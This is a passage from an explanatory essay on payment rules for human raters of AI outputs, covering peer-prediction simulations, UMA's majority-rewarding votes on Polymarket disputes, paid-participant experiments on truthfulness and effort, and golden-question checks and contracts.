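Strategies spread when they pay more than average and shrink when they pay less. The researchers measured how many starting mixtures of strategies lead to a population in which everyone is honest. These mixtures form the basin of attraction of honesty, and a large basin suggests that honesty would survive even if many raters were dishonest at first.

Under the quadratic rule, honest rating has a small basin in the running example. Suppose some raters are honest and the rest always say "safe". Even if reading takes no effort, honest raters earn more than the others only when they make up more than 78% of the population. If they start at 70%, their share shrinks until everyone always says "safe", although honest rating is an equilibrium.

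Shnayder and colleagues found similar patterns in their simulations. In one artificial setting, two kinds of item were equally common, and raters judged one kind correctly 80% of the time and the other 90%. Under output agreement, populations in which at least half the raters were honest could still end up with everyone giving the same answer. Unanimity isn't an equilibrium under Jurca and Faltings's four-rater rule, but many populations still settled very close to it.

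Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, by contrast, every starting mixture of honest raters and raters who always gave the same answer ended up all honest. The researchers also tested a logarithmic version of the peer truth serum, which compares how common an answer is among an item's raters with how common it is overall. With an unlimited number of raters per item, the result was the same. With 16 peers per item, however, everyone could still end up always giving the same answer if enough raters did so at the start.

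They then used the online-course peer assessments that had also served to test correlated agreement. Again assuming the marks were honest, they estimated how students' judgements were related on each question. They ran each rule from 100 random starting mixtures, which included students who marked too high, marked too low or merged neighbouring marks. Correlated agreement and the logarithmic rule with unlimited peers led to honesty most reliably. Counting only identical marks as matches gave very uneven results across questions, and the logarithmic rule did worse with three peers, a realistic number for an online course.

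This is good evidence that comparing many items makes it harder for constant answers to take over. It is weaker evidence that raters would learn to be careful, because the simulation treated honest rating as effortless. When reading takes effort, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule no longer leads raters to honesty from every starting mix of strategies, because a rater is better off reading only if enough peers also read.

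The simulated raters also had no shared cue to follow, such as the word "however". If about 3% of raters began by following that word and the rest were honest, following it would already pay slightly more than honesty, and the share of raters doing so would grow.

Results also depend on how people learn. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) shows that raters may never settle on honesty even if they have no regret, meaning that in the long run they do about as well as they would have done with the best single strategy. The paper also proves that raters become honest under correlated agreement if they adjust their strategies only according to the total reward each strategy has earned and, roughly speaking, come to rely fully on the one that has earned the most. Whether real people learn like this is a question for experiments, and those with paid participants have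 had mixed results.

### Voters who earn more by joining the majority

Some cryptocurrency systems use a form of output agreement to settle disputes over money. On Polymarket, a platform where people bet on events, anyone can propose how an event turned out by putting down a $750 bond (CoinDesk, 2025). If nobody challenges the proposal, it stands. If someone does, the dispute can go to a vote among people who hold tokens of a separate service called UMA, with each vote weighted by the voter's tokens.

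UMA's *DVM 2.0* describes this as a "schelling point" vote, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate by choosing the answer they expect others to choose. Voters commit to their votes before anyone reveals them. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ*, those who vote incorrectly or not at all lose part of their staked tokens, which go to the voters who were correct. In practice, "correct" means in the majority, and UMA tells prospective voters that those who vote with the majority earn rewards.

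A voter who wants to keep their tokens should therefore vote for whichever outcome they expect to win. If the facts are clear, that will usually be the true one, because it is the easiest answer for strangers to coordinate on. But a voter who thinks the answer is "no" has a reason to vote "yes" if most tokens seem likely to go that way. Since votes are weighted by tokens, a few large holders can determine which side wins.

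People had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April 2025. CoinDesk reported that the market's probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25, although no official agreement had been reached. The market settled as "yes", and many users suspected that someone with a large number of UMA tokens had manipulated it.

That suspicion is unproven. Smaller voters may instead have followed what they thought was the winning side, or voters may have sincerely read the terms of the bet more loosely than the losing traders did. A vote that rewards the majority can produce the same count in each case, so we can't tell from the outcome alone which explanation is right.

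Later reporting gives more reason to doubt that UMA's voters judge independently. A Wall Street Journal investigation, carried by Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* (2026), linked at least 60% of active UMA voters over the past year to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. The ten largest wallets held more than half the votes in most disputes. Voters also debate cases on a public forum, and some traders use the choices of one group, which controls about 8% of the votes, to predict the result. Voters could use that group's position as a shared cue, even though votes are initially secret.

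A spokesman for UMA's overseers told the Journal that they had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. One voter who bet on the disputes he helped to settle argued that betting made him more careful, since voters with no bets spent "five minutes max" on research. His argument has some merit, because voters who are paid for joining the majority earn nothing extra by studying a case more closely than the majority will. But a bet also gives a voter a reason to look only for evidence that supports his side.

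Polymarket says that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a UMA vote, so most outcomes are clear enough that nobody forces one. The voters get the cases where people disagree about what happened or what the rules mean, and in those cases a voter can least rely on others to coordinate on the truth. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (October 2026) reported that Polymarket was testing a new system that can settle bets with UMA or with other sources of data. A data feed can report the price of a currency, but it can't settle a dispute like one from spring 2026, when traders disagreed over whether Israel's truce with the Lebanese government counted as a ceasefire with Hezbollah. In the vote on that dispute, 87% of the tokens went to "yes".

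## Experiments with paid participants

Nobody can tell how UMA's voters would have voted under a different payment rule, but experimenters can test the effect of such rules by paying comparable groups of people in different ways and comparing their answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 rules and the experiments that tested them. Lehmann found "limited and generally weak" evidence that the rules make people more truthful. He attributes this mainly to the rules' complexity, because people can't respond to a payment rule they don't understand.

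### Paying for matches on tedious tasks

Several experiments took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) used it to compare 14 incentive schemes by having workers classify the content of a website. Workers did best when the researchers described the Bayesian Truth Serum to them or penalised them for disagreeing with their peers. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) reports that Shaw and colleagues concluded that workers are more objective when they think about what others would answer. It also describes a study by Huang and Fu (2013), in which people counted the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for matching a random peer improved accuracy more than a bonus for matching the correct answer.

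In both tasks the possible answers were about equally likely, so workers had no popular answer to default to. Faltings and colleagues designed a task that gave them one. Workers counted the cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones they could see in a photograph of a crowd. The correct answer was 34. Without a bonus, their average count was off by about 1.1. When the researchers told workers that such images contained 60 devices on average, the error rose to 5.6. Collecting more answers wouldn't remove this error, because all the workers had been given the same misleading number.

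The researchers then offered bonuses under several rules, including the peer truth serum, which pays more for matching on rarer answers. They set the expected bonus at about 5 cents under each rule. Faltings and colleagues report that the peer truth serum corrected the bias and increased accuracy by up to 80%. If that figure refers to the error of 5.6, the rule reduced the error to about 1.1, its level before anyone mentioned the number 60. Workers could all have answered 60 to match strangers without counting, but accuracy would then have fallen.

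The number 60 worked like a shared cue, since workers could see it without effort and it made their answers more similar. The researchers knew which answers the cue favoured because they had planted it, but a company that doesn't know what cue its raters are using can't reduce the payment for following it.

In *Incentives for effort in crowdsourcing using the peer truth serum*, Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016) developed a version of the rule that compares answers across similar tasks. They report that an experiment supported its theoretical properties.

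Paying people to match others' forecasts can also make their own more accurate. Lehmann describes a trial by Karger and colleagues (2021), in which 1,284 people were randomly assigned to three groups and given ten forecasting tasks. One group had no incentive to be accurate, a second earned more for forecasts closer to the truth, and a third earned more for forecasts closer to those of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasting. The third group was significantly more accurate than the group without an incentive. But Lehmann notes that people in the third group may have seen the superforecasters' predictions as a good substitute for the truth. If so, the trial shows that people work harder when paid to match experts, and matching experts is easier to arrange than honest agreement among equals.

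### A game in which players learned to ignore what they knew

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested whether people would settle on a truthful equilibrium or an uninformative one. Nearly 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers played a game about children collecting sweets at Halloween. In each round, the computer picked one of two houses with equal probability. M&M's made up 20% of the sweets at one house and 70% at the other, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player privately received one sweet from the chosen house and then reported which kind it was, truthfully or not. Getting an M&M was therefore evidence that the other players had got one too.

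Players stayed in the same group for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk to each other, but after each round they saw a summary of what the others had claimed. Each player earned $1 plus the average of their payments over all the rounds. The researchers explained the rules in an 11-page tutorial, and players had to pass a quiz before starting.

Four versions of the game used payment rules under which honesty was an equilibrium. In a fifth version, people played alone for fixed pay.

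| Payment rule | Group size | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all always make the same claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, and M&M's pay more | 3 | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% of groups ended up always claiming M&M's |
| Matching pays the same for both | 3 | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of groups ended up always claiming gummy bears |
| Unanimity is not an equilibrium | 4 | $0.90 | $0.80 | No group became honest |
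| Unanimity pays very little | 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | No group became honest |
| Fixed pay | 1 | $0.90 | – | Two thirds of players were honest in every round |

Under the first rule, about a third of players claimed M&M's throughout the game, and another third switched to it partway through. The second rule paid the same for both kinds of match, which the researchers hoped would make it harder to coordinate. But 55% of all sweets were gummy bears, and some players wrote afterwards that they had noticed this and deliberately coordinated on gummy bears. At most about 5% of groups became honest under either rule.

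The two four-player rules discouraged players from all making the same claim, but they didn't make players honest, so the answers were still of little use to a requester. Under the rule where unanimity was not an equilibrium, more than half of the players answered almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what to do. Under the rule where unanimity paid very little, about a quarter of players still ended up always claiming M&M's, which had the highest possible payment.

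Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than strategic play. Their players didn't have to work to learn which sweet they had, because the computer showed them. With fixed pay, reporting it honestly was easiest. A payment table gave them a reason to look for a strategy that paid more, and under the first two rules they found one, earning more on average than honest groups would have.

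The comparison with fixed pay has some weaknesses. The people on fixed pay also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so the difference may partly come from seeing what others did. The researchers ran the versions one after another instead of assigning people to them at random. They also made sure to tell players that a false claim was perfectly acceptable, which a company would be unlikely to tell its raters. But these weaknesses don't explain why so many groups moved towards unanimity during the game.

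### Telling people that honesty pays

Most experiments with the Bayesian Truth Serum haven't shown participants how it works. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) used it in an anonymous survey that asked psychologists whether they had engaged in questionable research practices. Gao and colleagues report that psychologists admitted to more of these practices under the Truth Serum than in a control group. They were probably more honest, since few people have a reason to confess to something they haven't done, but nobody could check their answers.

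In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) used tasks where they could check the overall pattern of answers, if not each answer. They asked people to flip a coin five times in private and paid them 1 cent for each head they reported. About 2,000 people in a control group received no other incentive. Another 1,800 learned that an algorithm from MIT would score how truthful and informative they were, and that the top third would receive 50 cents. Honest people would report tails about 50% of the time. The control group reported tails 43% of the time and the Truth Serum group 47%, so a little over half of the apparent lying disappeared.

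In a similar experiment, about 3,000 people rolled dice and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Under the Truth Serum, their reports were again closer to what honest people would report. One group could see the score each answer would currently earn, but its reports of individual rolls were not significantly more honest than those of people who only knew that an algorithm was scoring them. Control groups with higher pay were no more honest, so the extra money alone doesn't explain the improvement.

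Both experiments show that people lie less when they believe that someone is scoring their honesty. They are weaker evidence for the Truth Serum, which works only if a person's own answer helps to predict other people's answers. The result of one fair coin flip doesn't help to predict the result of another, so people who flipped heads and people who flipped tails should have had the same expectations about others, and the rule gave them no reason to report different results. Frank and colleagues found that people who reported more heads also predicted more heads from others, but this could be because people who lie expect others to lie. The researchers acknowledge that the threat of an algorithm might work no better than the threat of "an angry god".

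They also asked roughly 1,900 people to say what payment they would accept, between 10 cents and $1, for answering 20 questions about state capitals. Fewer people asked for the full dollar under the Truth Serum. Since nobody knows what people would honestly have accepted, the result shows that the incentive changed their answers but not that the answers became more truthful.

Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested whether Truth Serum payments could work without telling people that honest answers earn more. Schoenegger and Verheyen report in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* that the study paid 27 people without explaining the payments or asking for honest answers, and still found the incentive to tell the truth effective. If people can respond to the scores alone, the Truth Serum doesn't work only by intimidating them, but 27 people is a very small sample for such an important point.

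Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to replicate an earlier study in which the Truth Serum had changed people's answers to four out of seven survey questions. They recruited 706 people in the UK and asked how strongly they agreed with statements on subjects such as torture, modesty and free choice. They had published their plan for the analysis before collecting the data, so they couldn't choose a method that suited the results. Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups:

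- The control group received £1.15 and predicted other people's answers only after answering all the questions.
- The extra-money group did the same, but the top third could also earn £1 for the "quality" of their answers.
- The prediction group made a prediction alongside each answer and had no bonus.
- The Truth Serum group also made a prediction alongside each answer. Its members read that an algorithm rewarded truthful answers, and the top third received £1.

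The Truth Serum group didn't differ significantly from the control group on any of the seven questions. One result came close, with a p-value of 0.007006 against a threshold of 0.007. The researchers had divided the usual 0.05 by seven and rounded the result down from 0.00714. Without the rounding, this difference would have counted as significant. However, their main test ignored random variation in the control group's answers, which makes differences look more certain than they are. When they used a test that allows for random variation in both groups, they found no significant differences between any of the four groups.

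The study was large enough to detect effects about as large as those found earlier, but it could have missed smaller ones. It also asked about opinions that most people had no obvious reason to hide. A rule that discourages lying can't change much if people are already telling the truth, so the result doesn't contradict the coin and dice experiments, where people earned money by lying. The result does suggest that the Truth Serum adds little to an ordinary opinion survey.

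### Betting on other people's answers

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, designed a rule that participants could understand. The requester asks a yes-or-no question and announces what share of people they expect to say yes. The payments are then:

- for answering yes: actual share of yes answers − expected share
- for answering no: expected share − actual share

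If everyone gives the same answer, the requester cancels all the bets and pays nothing.

Suppose many raters judge each reply in the running example, and the requester announces that it expects 26% of answers to be "harmful". If a rater's peers are honest, each answer has the same expected score as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, so an honest rater again averages 0.065 points. Raters don't have to make predictions or judge several items, but the requester has to know the usual share of "harmful" answers and raters have to accept that figure.

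Honesty is again only one of several equilibria. Unanimous bets are cancelled, so raters earn nothing if they all say "safe" or if they all answer according to whether the reply contains the word "however". But if even one rater in a large group dissents on every reply, the bets stand, and the raters who use the "however" rule earn about 0.5 points per reply.

The researchers tested whether the rule motivates people to put in effort. They showed each of 210 students, all US citizens, ten pairs of boxes containing yellow and blue balls. A virtual coin flip had selected one box in each pair, and participants had to guess which. Before guessing, they could see one ball from the selected box if they first counted the zeros in a grid of ones and zeros. One group received a fixed £3.25. A second also gained 20 pence for each correct guess and lost 20 pence for each wrong one. A third bet on how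 many other participants would choose the same box, with similar average stakes.

People in the betting group were 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to do the counting than people on fixed pay. Paying for correct guesses raised the figure by 23 points, so betting on peers had about two thirds of that effect without using the right answer. The sample was modest, so the true effect of betting could plausibly be as small as 4 points or as large as 27. People who saw a ball usually chose the box it pointed to, however they were paid. The bets made people look more often, but they had no temptation in this experiment to lie about what they saw.

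In a second experiment, in autumn 2020, Baillon and colleagues asked students in the UK whether they had been in eight situations that went against Covid-19 guidance, such as standing less than two metres from someone in a queue. Participants in the betting group saw what share of people had said yes the week before. They gained a penny for every percentage point that the share giving their own answer rose, and lost a penny for every point it fell. Two other groups received fixed pay, and one of these also saw the previous week's figures.

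The researchers ran the survey in two successive weeks, with different people each time. When asked whether a situation had happened at least once in the past seven days, the betting group said yes more often than people on fixed pay, by about 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 to 9 in the second. Seeing the previous figures without betting had no significant effect. Betting made no difference when the question was whether a situation had happened at least twice. The researchers suggest that people find repeated breaches harder to excuse and so more embarrassing to admit.

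The extra admissions might instead come from gambling. If only 10% of people said yes last week, a bet on yes can win up to 90 pence and lose at most 10, and the limits are reversed for a bet on no. The researchers recognised this problem and left out questions about situations that had happened three or more times, since almost nobody had said yes to those. But gambling doesn't fit the overall pattern very well. It should have been more tempting on the "at least twice" questions, since fewer people say yes to those than to "at least once", but the bets had no effect on them.

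### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain why some groups became more careful or honest while others learned to ignore what they knew.

| Experiment | Did an honest answer take work? | What did participants know about the rule? | Could they learn from their peers' answers? | Did researchers know the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sweets | No | The full payment table | Yes, after every round | Yes, for each player |
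| Faltings and colleagues, counting devices | Yes | A simplified version | No | Yes |
| Frank and colleagues, coins and dice | Very little | That it rewarded honesty, and in one group the current scores | Only through the scores | Only the overall pattern |
| Schoenegger and Verheyen, opinions | Some thought | That it rewarded honesty | No | No |
| Baillon and colleagues, boxes | Yes | The full rule | No | Yes |
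| Baillon and colleagues, Covid-19 | Some recollection | The full rule | Only the previous week's totals | No |

Repetition probably explains much of the coordination in the Halloween game. Players could see that their partners kept claiming the same sweet and join in. Most of the other participants couldn't find out what their peers were doing. Faltings and colleagues object that a repeated game is far from normal online work. This is true of three people playing together for 20 rounds, but raters who do the same job every day can also learn which answers pay. A one-round experiment can't show whether they would.

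The effort a task takes matters because it determines how well people behave without the payment rule. When the computer showed people their sweet, most of those on fixed pay reported it honestly, so a new rule could hardly improve their answers and could easily make them worse. When people had to count zeros or cameras, fixed pay gave them a reason to skip the work, and a bonus could help. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to work in which honest answers take effort. But that effort also makes coordination more attractive, because raters who coordinate can avoid it. None of the experiments in the table combined tedious work with repeated feedback from the same peers, so they can't show which effect would be stronger.

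Participants also had different ideas of what they were being paid for. Players in the Halloween game could see the payment table and used it to find profitable strategies. People in the Truth Serum experiments had usually read only that honesty pays, an approach Baillon and colleagues call the "intimidation method". It may work well in a single survey, but raters who are paid every week can compare their earnings and find out whether the promise is true. Explaining the rule doesn't necessarily lead to coordination, though, since people who understood the peer bets still worked harder than people on fixed pay. Players probably need both a clear rule and a way to observe each other in order to coordinate.

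Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers measured success. In the box experiment they could see who had done the counting, and in the Halloween game they knew every player's sweet. In the surveys about research practices and Covid-19, they inferred honesty from an increase in embarrassing answers. Schoenegger and Verheyen could measure only whether the distribution of answers changed. The distribution could stay the same even if an incentive made some people more careful, and it could change without anyone becoming more honest.

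These explanations fit the results but are still conjectures. To test them properly, researchers would have to vary one feature at a time, for instance by running the Halloween game with and without the summary of other players' claims.

### What the experiments leave open about professional raters

None of these experiments studied people who rate AI outputs for a living. Most participants were strangers who took part once, for a few minutes. A typical Halloween game lasted about five minutes, long enough for many groups to coordinate without talking. Professional raters may work on the same project for months and can talk to each other. Gao and colleagues let each person play only once and watched the forums where Mechanical Turk workers gather so that nobody would discuss the game, but a company can't run its rating work under those restrictions.

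The tasks were also much simpler. A player either received M&M's or didn't, and a photograph contains a certain number of cameras. Raters of chatbot replies have to interpret guidelines, notice mistakes in subjects they may not know well, and sometimes choose between two replies that are about equally good. An incentive that persuades someone to count zeros won't necessarily help them recognise dangerous medical advice. The experiments also can't show whether professional raters would start to base their ratings on an easily noticed feature, such as length, in order to agree, because nobody gave participants long texts to judge over many rounds.

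Professional raters on fixed pay may also have more reason to be careful than participants in an online experiment, who lose little by being careless. A professional might lose future work if a manager notices careless ratings. An agreement bonus could therefore bring less benefit than it did in the experiments, and it could do more harm if it encourages conscientious raters to think about what their colleagues will say.

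A more informative experiment would randomly assign professional raters to fixed pay or an agreement bonus for several weeks. Experts would judge some replies in advance, without the raters knowing which ones. If the raters on the bonus agreed with each other more often than those on fixed pay, but were no closer to the experts' judgments, the company would know it was paying for coordination.

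## Checking some answers and setting the pay

The requester can also have experts judge some replies in advance and use their judgments to help set raters' pay. The requester mixes those replies in with the ordinary ones and pays raters for matching the experts on them. Comparing some reports with a trusted answer is called a spot check, and researchers often call the hidden items golden questions. Raters can't tell which items count toward their pay, so they have a reason to be careful with all of them.

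### Choosing what to check

The simplest way to use a check is to pay a bonus whenever the rater's report matches the expert's answer. In the running example, if the requester checks replies at random, raters earn more on average by always saying "safe", which is right 90% of the time, than by working carefully, which is right only 80% of the time.

The requester can avoid this by making sure that half of the checked replies are harmful. Saying "safe" every time then matches 50% of the expert's answers, while careful work still matches 80% and so earns 0.3 more bonuses per check on average. A rater who judges a reply "harmful" also earns more by saying so, even knowing that most such judgements are false alarms, because only checked replies affect the bonus and 80% of "harmful" judgements on those replies are correct.

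If reading costs the rater c per reply, the share of replies that the requester must check is

c / (0.3 × bonus).

With a $2 bonus and a reading cost of 5 cents, about 8% of replies must be checked. At the 10-cent cost assumed in earlier examples, the share is about 17%. A bigger bonus allows fewer checks and leaves a careful rater's average pay the same, at about 27 cents per reply for a 10-cent cost, but it makes the pay less predictable.

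Trusted answers don't have to be perfect. If the experts are right 90% of the time, a careful rater matches them on 74% of checks instead of 80%, and the 8% rises to about 10%.

To find enough harmful replies, experts would have to read about ten ordinary replies for each harmful one. The requester could instead check replies at random and subtract chance agreement, as Gao and colleagues do in the work that established the shared-cue theorem. Raters who always give the same answer then earn nothing on average, as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, but careful work earns only 0.108 points per check. At $2 per point, the requester would have to check 46% of replies to cover a 10-cent cost.

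### Checks with and without peer prediction

A requester who checks only some items still has to decide what to pay for the rest. Gao and colleagues compare paying a fixed sum for every unchecked item with paying a peer prediction score. They prove that peer prediction often requires no fewer checks, even though it uses extra information.

Suppose the requester uses correlated agreement on unchecked replies, at $1.54 per point, and all raters mark a reply "harmful" if it contains the word "however". They earn 77 cents per unchecked reply, while honest raters would earn 10 cents. Half of the checked replies are harmful, so following the word matches the expert, and earns the $2 bonus, half the time. With a 10-cent reading cost, raters as a group earn more by rating honestly only if the requester checks at least 61% of replies. A single rater gains by switching to honest rating while everyone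 else follows the word only if the requester checks about 64%.

Checking 17% of replies is enough if the requester pays a fixed amount for the rest. A rater's pay then doesn't depend on what other raters do, so careful work is the best choice even if no other rater reads the items. If the requester adds peer prediction, the checks also have to outweigh the money that raters can earn by coordinating.

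If raters have an equilibrium that takes no effort and would pay them all more than honesty, even if reading were effortless and nobody checked anything, the general theorem applies. Adding peer prediction then can't reduce the share of answers that must be checked to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. Gao and colleagues show that output agreement, correlated agreement, the robust Bayesian Truth Serum and every other universal rule they knew of have such an equilibrium. Their proof assumes that raters can see, without effort, a cue that divides the items evenly among the possible answers. For rules under which raters also report predictions, it assumes a scoring rule that treats all answers alike.

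This is a demanding standard. A requester who accepts honesty as one equilibrium among several can use peer prediction with no checks. Gao and colleagues also count only the checks and treat the rewards as free, which makes sense for grades or points but not for wages. They assume that raters care only about their average reward, and that careful work earns enough more on a check than following the cue to make up for the effort. If the cue were as accurate as reading, no number of checks would make raters read, but the requester wouldn't need them to.

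They also assume that the requester decides what to check without looking at the reports. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* suggests relaxing this assumption, since checks that depend on the reports might detect and discourage uninformative equilibria more efficiently. For example, the requester could check more often when raters agree suspiciously well.

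A requester can also make a few trusted answers cover more raters by arranging the raters in layers. Gao and colleagues describe a peer-grading scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues (2015) in which teachers check only the top layer of students, and each lower layer is rewarded for agreeing with the layer above. The top layer has a reason to be honest, so the next layer does too, and so on down. Honesty is the only equilibrium, provided the checks are strong enough and every student knows which layer they are in.

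### Contracts for people who compare replies

Checking raters' answers against an expert's is harder when raters say which of two replies they prefer, because on close calls the comparison reveals little about how careful the rater was. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues propose self-consistency monitoring, which tests whether a rater's answers agree with each other.

Suppose the company shows a rater the same comparison twice, some time apart. A careful rater gives the same answer both times, and a careless one flips a coin. If the rater takes care with probability η each time, the two answers will agree with probability

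(1 + η²)/2.

The share of people who prefer each reply doesn't appear in this formula, so close comparisons are as useful as clear ones. But the test detects only random answers. A rater who always picks the longer reply is perfectly consistent, and so is one who remembers and repeats their earlier answers.

Whichever test the company uses, it must turn the result into pay. Liu and colleagues model this as a contract. The company announces how pay will depend on n monitored answers, and the rater then chooses how much care to take. They compare two kinds of contract with an ideal in which the company can see exactly how careful the rater is:

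- Under a binary contract, the rater gets a bonus for passing the test. The company's loss compared with the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n).
- Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the average result. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no other contract does better than this rate.

Monitoring 100 answers instead of 25 therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter of its former size under a linear contract, but only to about 42% under a binary one. These rates describe how quickly the loss falls, so they don't show which contract is better when the company monitors few answers. More informative tests reduce the loss in the same way as extra answers do.

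A binary contract improves slowly as golden questions are added, because raters adjust to it. Suppose the company uses 20 golden questions on which 95% of careful people agree, and pays a bonus for at least 15 correct answers. Careful raters almost always pass, while someone who flips a coin on every question passes 2% of the time. But a rater who takes care 70% of the time and flips a coin otherwise passes about 85% of the time. If the company uses 100 questions and requires 75 correct answers, that rater passes about 96% of the time. Slacking off a little is now less risky, so the company must raise the pass mark as well as add questions.

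In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu and colleagues show that the same slow rate holds for a broad class of tests. The rate is slow because raters reduce their effort until they are close to the pass mark, where luck still affects the result. If their effort were fixed, adding questions would quickly make the result almost certain. Earlier work found that binary contracts approach the ideal very quickly, but it assumed that raters choose from a few separate levels of effort and so can't slack off slightly.

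Both papers assume that raters dislike risk. According to the golden-questions paper, a single monitored answer would be enough for a rater who cares only about average pay, because the company could attach a large enough reward to it.

### What makes a good golden question

The theory in the golden-questions paper leads to two practical requirements. A golden question should have a clear answer, or a mismatch may only mean that the rater has a different opinion. It should also look like the other questions, or raters will recognise it and answer only that one carefully.

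Liu and colleagues find such questions by using a reward model to predict which reply people will prefer, then selecting the comparisons where its prediction is furthest from 50%. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, the model's predictions matched the human choices more than 90% of the time for the tenth of comparisons where it was most certain. They recommend using a few dozen to a hundred golden questions, because raters can game a small set, and suggest that experts review the selection.

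They then ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for research. Some of the checks were golden questions that the reward model had helped select. Others were ordinary comparisons with an added instruction such as "Please select the first option", a common attention check in surveys. For each type, they compared accuracy on the remaining questions between people who got every check right and people who missed at least one. The difference was larger for the golden questions, so those were better at identifying good raters.

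This supports the advice to make checks hard to spot, though 90 people divided among several groups is a small sample. The experiment shows how well the checks distinguish between raters, but not how much harder a bonus would make them work.

Another drawback of clear questions is that a rater may be able to answer them by skimming and still do badly on difficult comparisons. If the reward model's confidence comes from one reply being much longer or better formatted, a rater can pass the check by relying on the same feature. Experts who review the questions should therefore look for comparisons where the better reply is clear to a careful reader but not at a glance.

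### When the average isn't all that matters

Most guarantees for peer prediction concern a rater's average score. They can fail if the company pays a bonus for scores above some threshold, or if raters dislike risk. For instance, a bonus for top scores under the peer truth serum favours raters who always say "harmful".

Zhang and colleagues show that correlated agreement has a similar problem. In the running example, suppose two raters judge the same two replies, and each reply serves once as the bonus item and once as the penalty item. An honest rater with an honest peer scores 1 about 11.6% of the time, −1 about 5.1% of the time, and 0 otherwise. A rater who always says "safe" scores 0 every time. Honesty scores higher on average, but a rater would rather say "safe" if they mind losing a point more than 2.3 times as much as they enjoy gaining one, or if they expect to lose the job after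 a negative score.

Zhang and colleagues propose a stronger requirement, stochastic-dominance truthfulness. When peers are honest, honesty must give a rater at least as good a chance of reaching every possible score as any other strategy does:

P(honest score ≥ t) ≥ P(score from another strategy ≥ t), for every t.

Any rater who prefers higher scores to lower ones then does best by answering honestly, no matter what the company's threshold is or how much the rater dislikes risk.

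Any rule with a highest and a lowest possible score can meet this requirement if the requester turns the score into a lottery. The rater wins a fixed prize with probability

(score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

Only two outcomes are possible, so the rater cares only about the chance of winning, which rises in step with the average score. Under the peer truth serum in the running example, an honest rater would win about 30% of the time, and a rater who always gives the same answer would win 26%.

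The drawback of such lotteries, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser had also suggested, is that they add random variation. If the requester averages a rater's output agreement scores over 100 replies and then holds one lottery, the effect of effort on the result becomes ten times smaller relative to random variation. Zhang and colleagues partly offset this by splitting the replies into separate groups, holding a lottery for each and averaging the results. With K groups, the effect of effort relative to random variation is √K times as large as with a single lottery. The peer truth serum can use a separate lottery for each reply, but correlated agreement needs at least two replies per lottery.

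### Enforced agreement

Zhang and colleagues also designed a rule for two possible answers that needs no lottery. Enforced agreement pays for matches, like output agreement, but the requester decides in advance how many times each answer will count:

1. The requester sets a target, such as 26 "harmful" and 74 "safe" answers out of 100.
2. If a rater gives one answer too often, the requester picks some of those reports at random and switches them until the totals meet the target.
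3. The rater earns a point for each answer that now matches the peer's.

In the running example, a rater whose honest judgements happen to meet the target expects 68 matches. Under output agreement, a rater who always says "safe" expects 74. Under enforced agreement, the requester switches 26 of those answers to "harmful" at random, and the expected number of matches falls to about 61.5. Raters can't gain from overusing the popular answer, so they do best to show the requester which replies best fit the rarer one.

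Honesty meets the stronger requirement here because a dishonest rater can only swap answers, which lowers the expected number of matches. Suppose a rater reports one "harmful" judgement as "safe" and one "safe" judgement as "harmful", leaving the totals unchanged. The chances of matching change from 38.5% and 78.4% to 61.5% and 21.6%, so the rater loses about a third of a match on average.

The proof requires only that judgements be self-predicting, and it holds for any target. A requester who doesn't know how common each answer is can require 50 of each. An honest rater with 26 "harmful" judgements would then expect about 54 matches, while a rater who always gives the same answer would expect 50.

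With three or more possible answers, enforced agreement no longer meets the stronger requirement in general. It can still make honesty the best strategy on average, but only if the requester knows how raters' judgements are related. The rule also doesn't stop raters from relying on a shared cue. If they all mark a reply "harmful" whenever it contains a certain word, and that word appears in 26% of replies, they match every time.

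To see whether bonuses save money, Zhang and colleagues simulated 50 raters who each judged 50 items. They compared pay proportional to the score with a fixed bonus for scores in roughly the top quarter. Enforced agreement with a bonus cost the least for a given level of effort, and its advantage over proportional pay was larger when the company wanted more effort.

This seems to contradict the result that linear contracts approach the ideal faster than binary ones, but different assumptions probably explain the difference. The simulated raters didn't mind risk and couldn't receive negative pay, so proportional pay wasted money on points that anyone could earn by guessing. In the contract models, raters dislike risk, so the company has to compensate them for the uncertainty of a bonus. Neither analysis covers contests in which raters earn money by outscoring each other. Zhang and colleagues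 warn that even their stronger form of truthfulness doesn't guarantee honesty in such contests, because a rater might improve their rank by changing how their score varies with other raters' scores.

### How well scores reflect effort

Scores that reward honesty on average may still be too noisy to be useful. Sensitivity measures how strongly a rater's expected score responds to effort, relative to the score's random variation:

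sensitivity = (change in expected score per unit of effort) / (standard deviation of the score).

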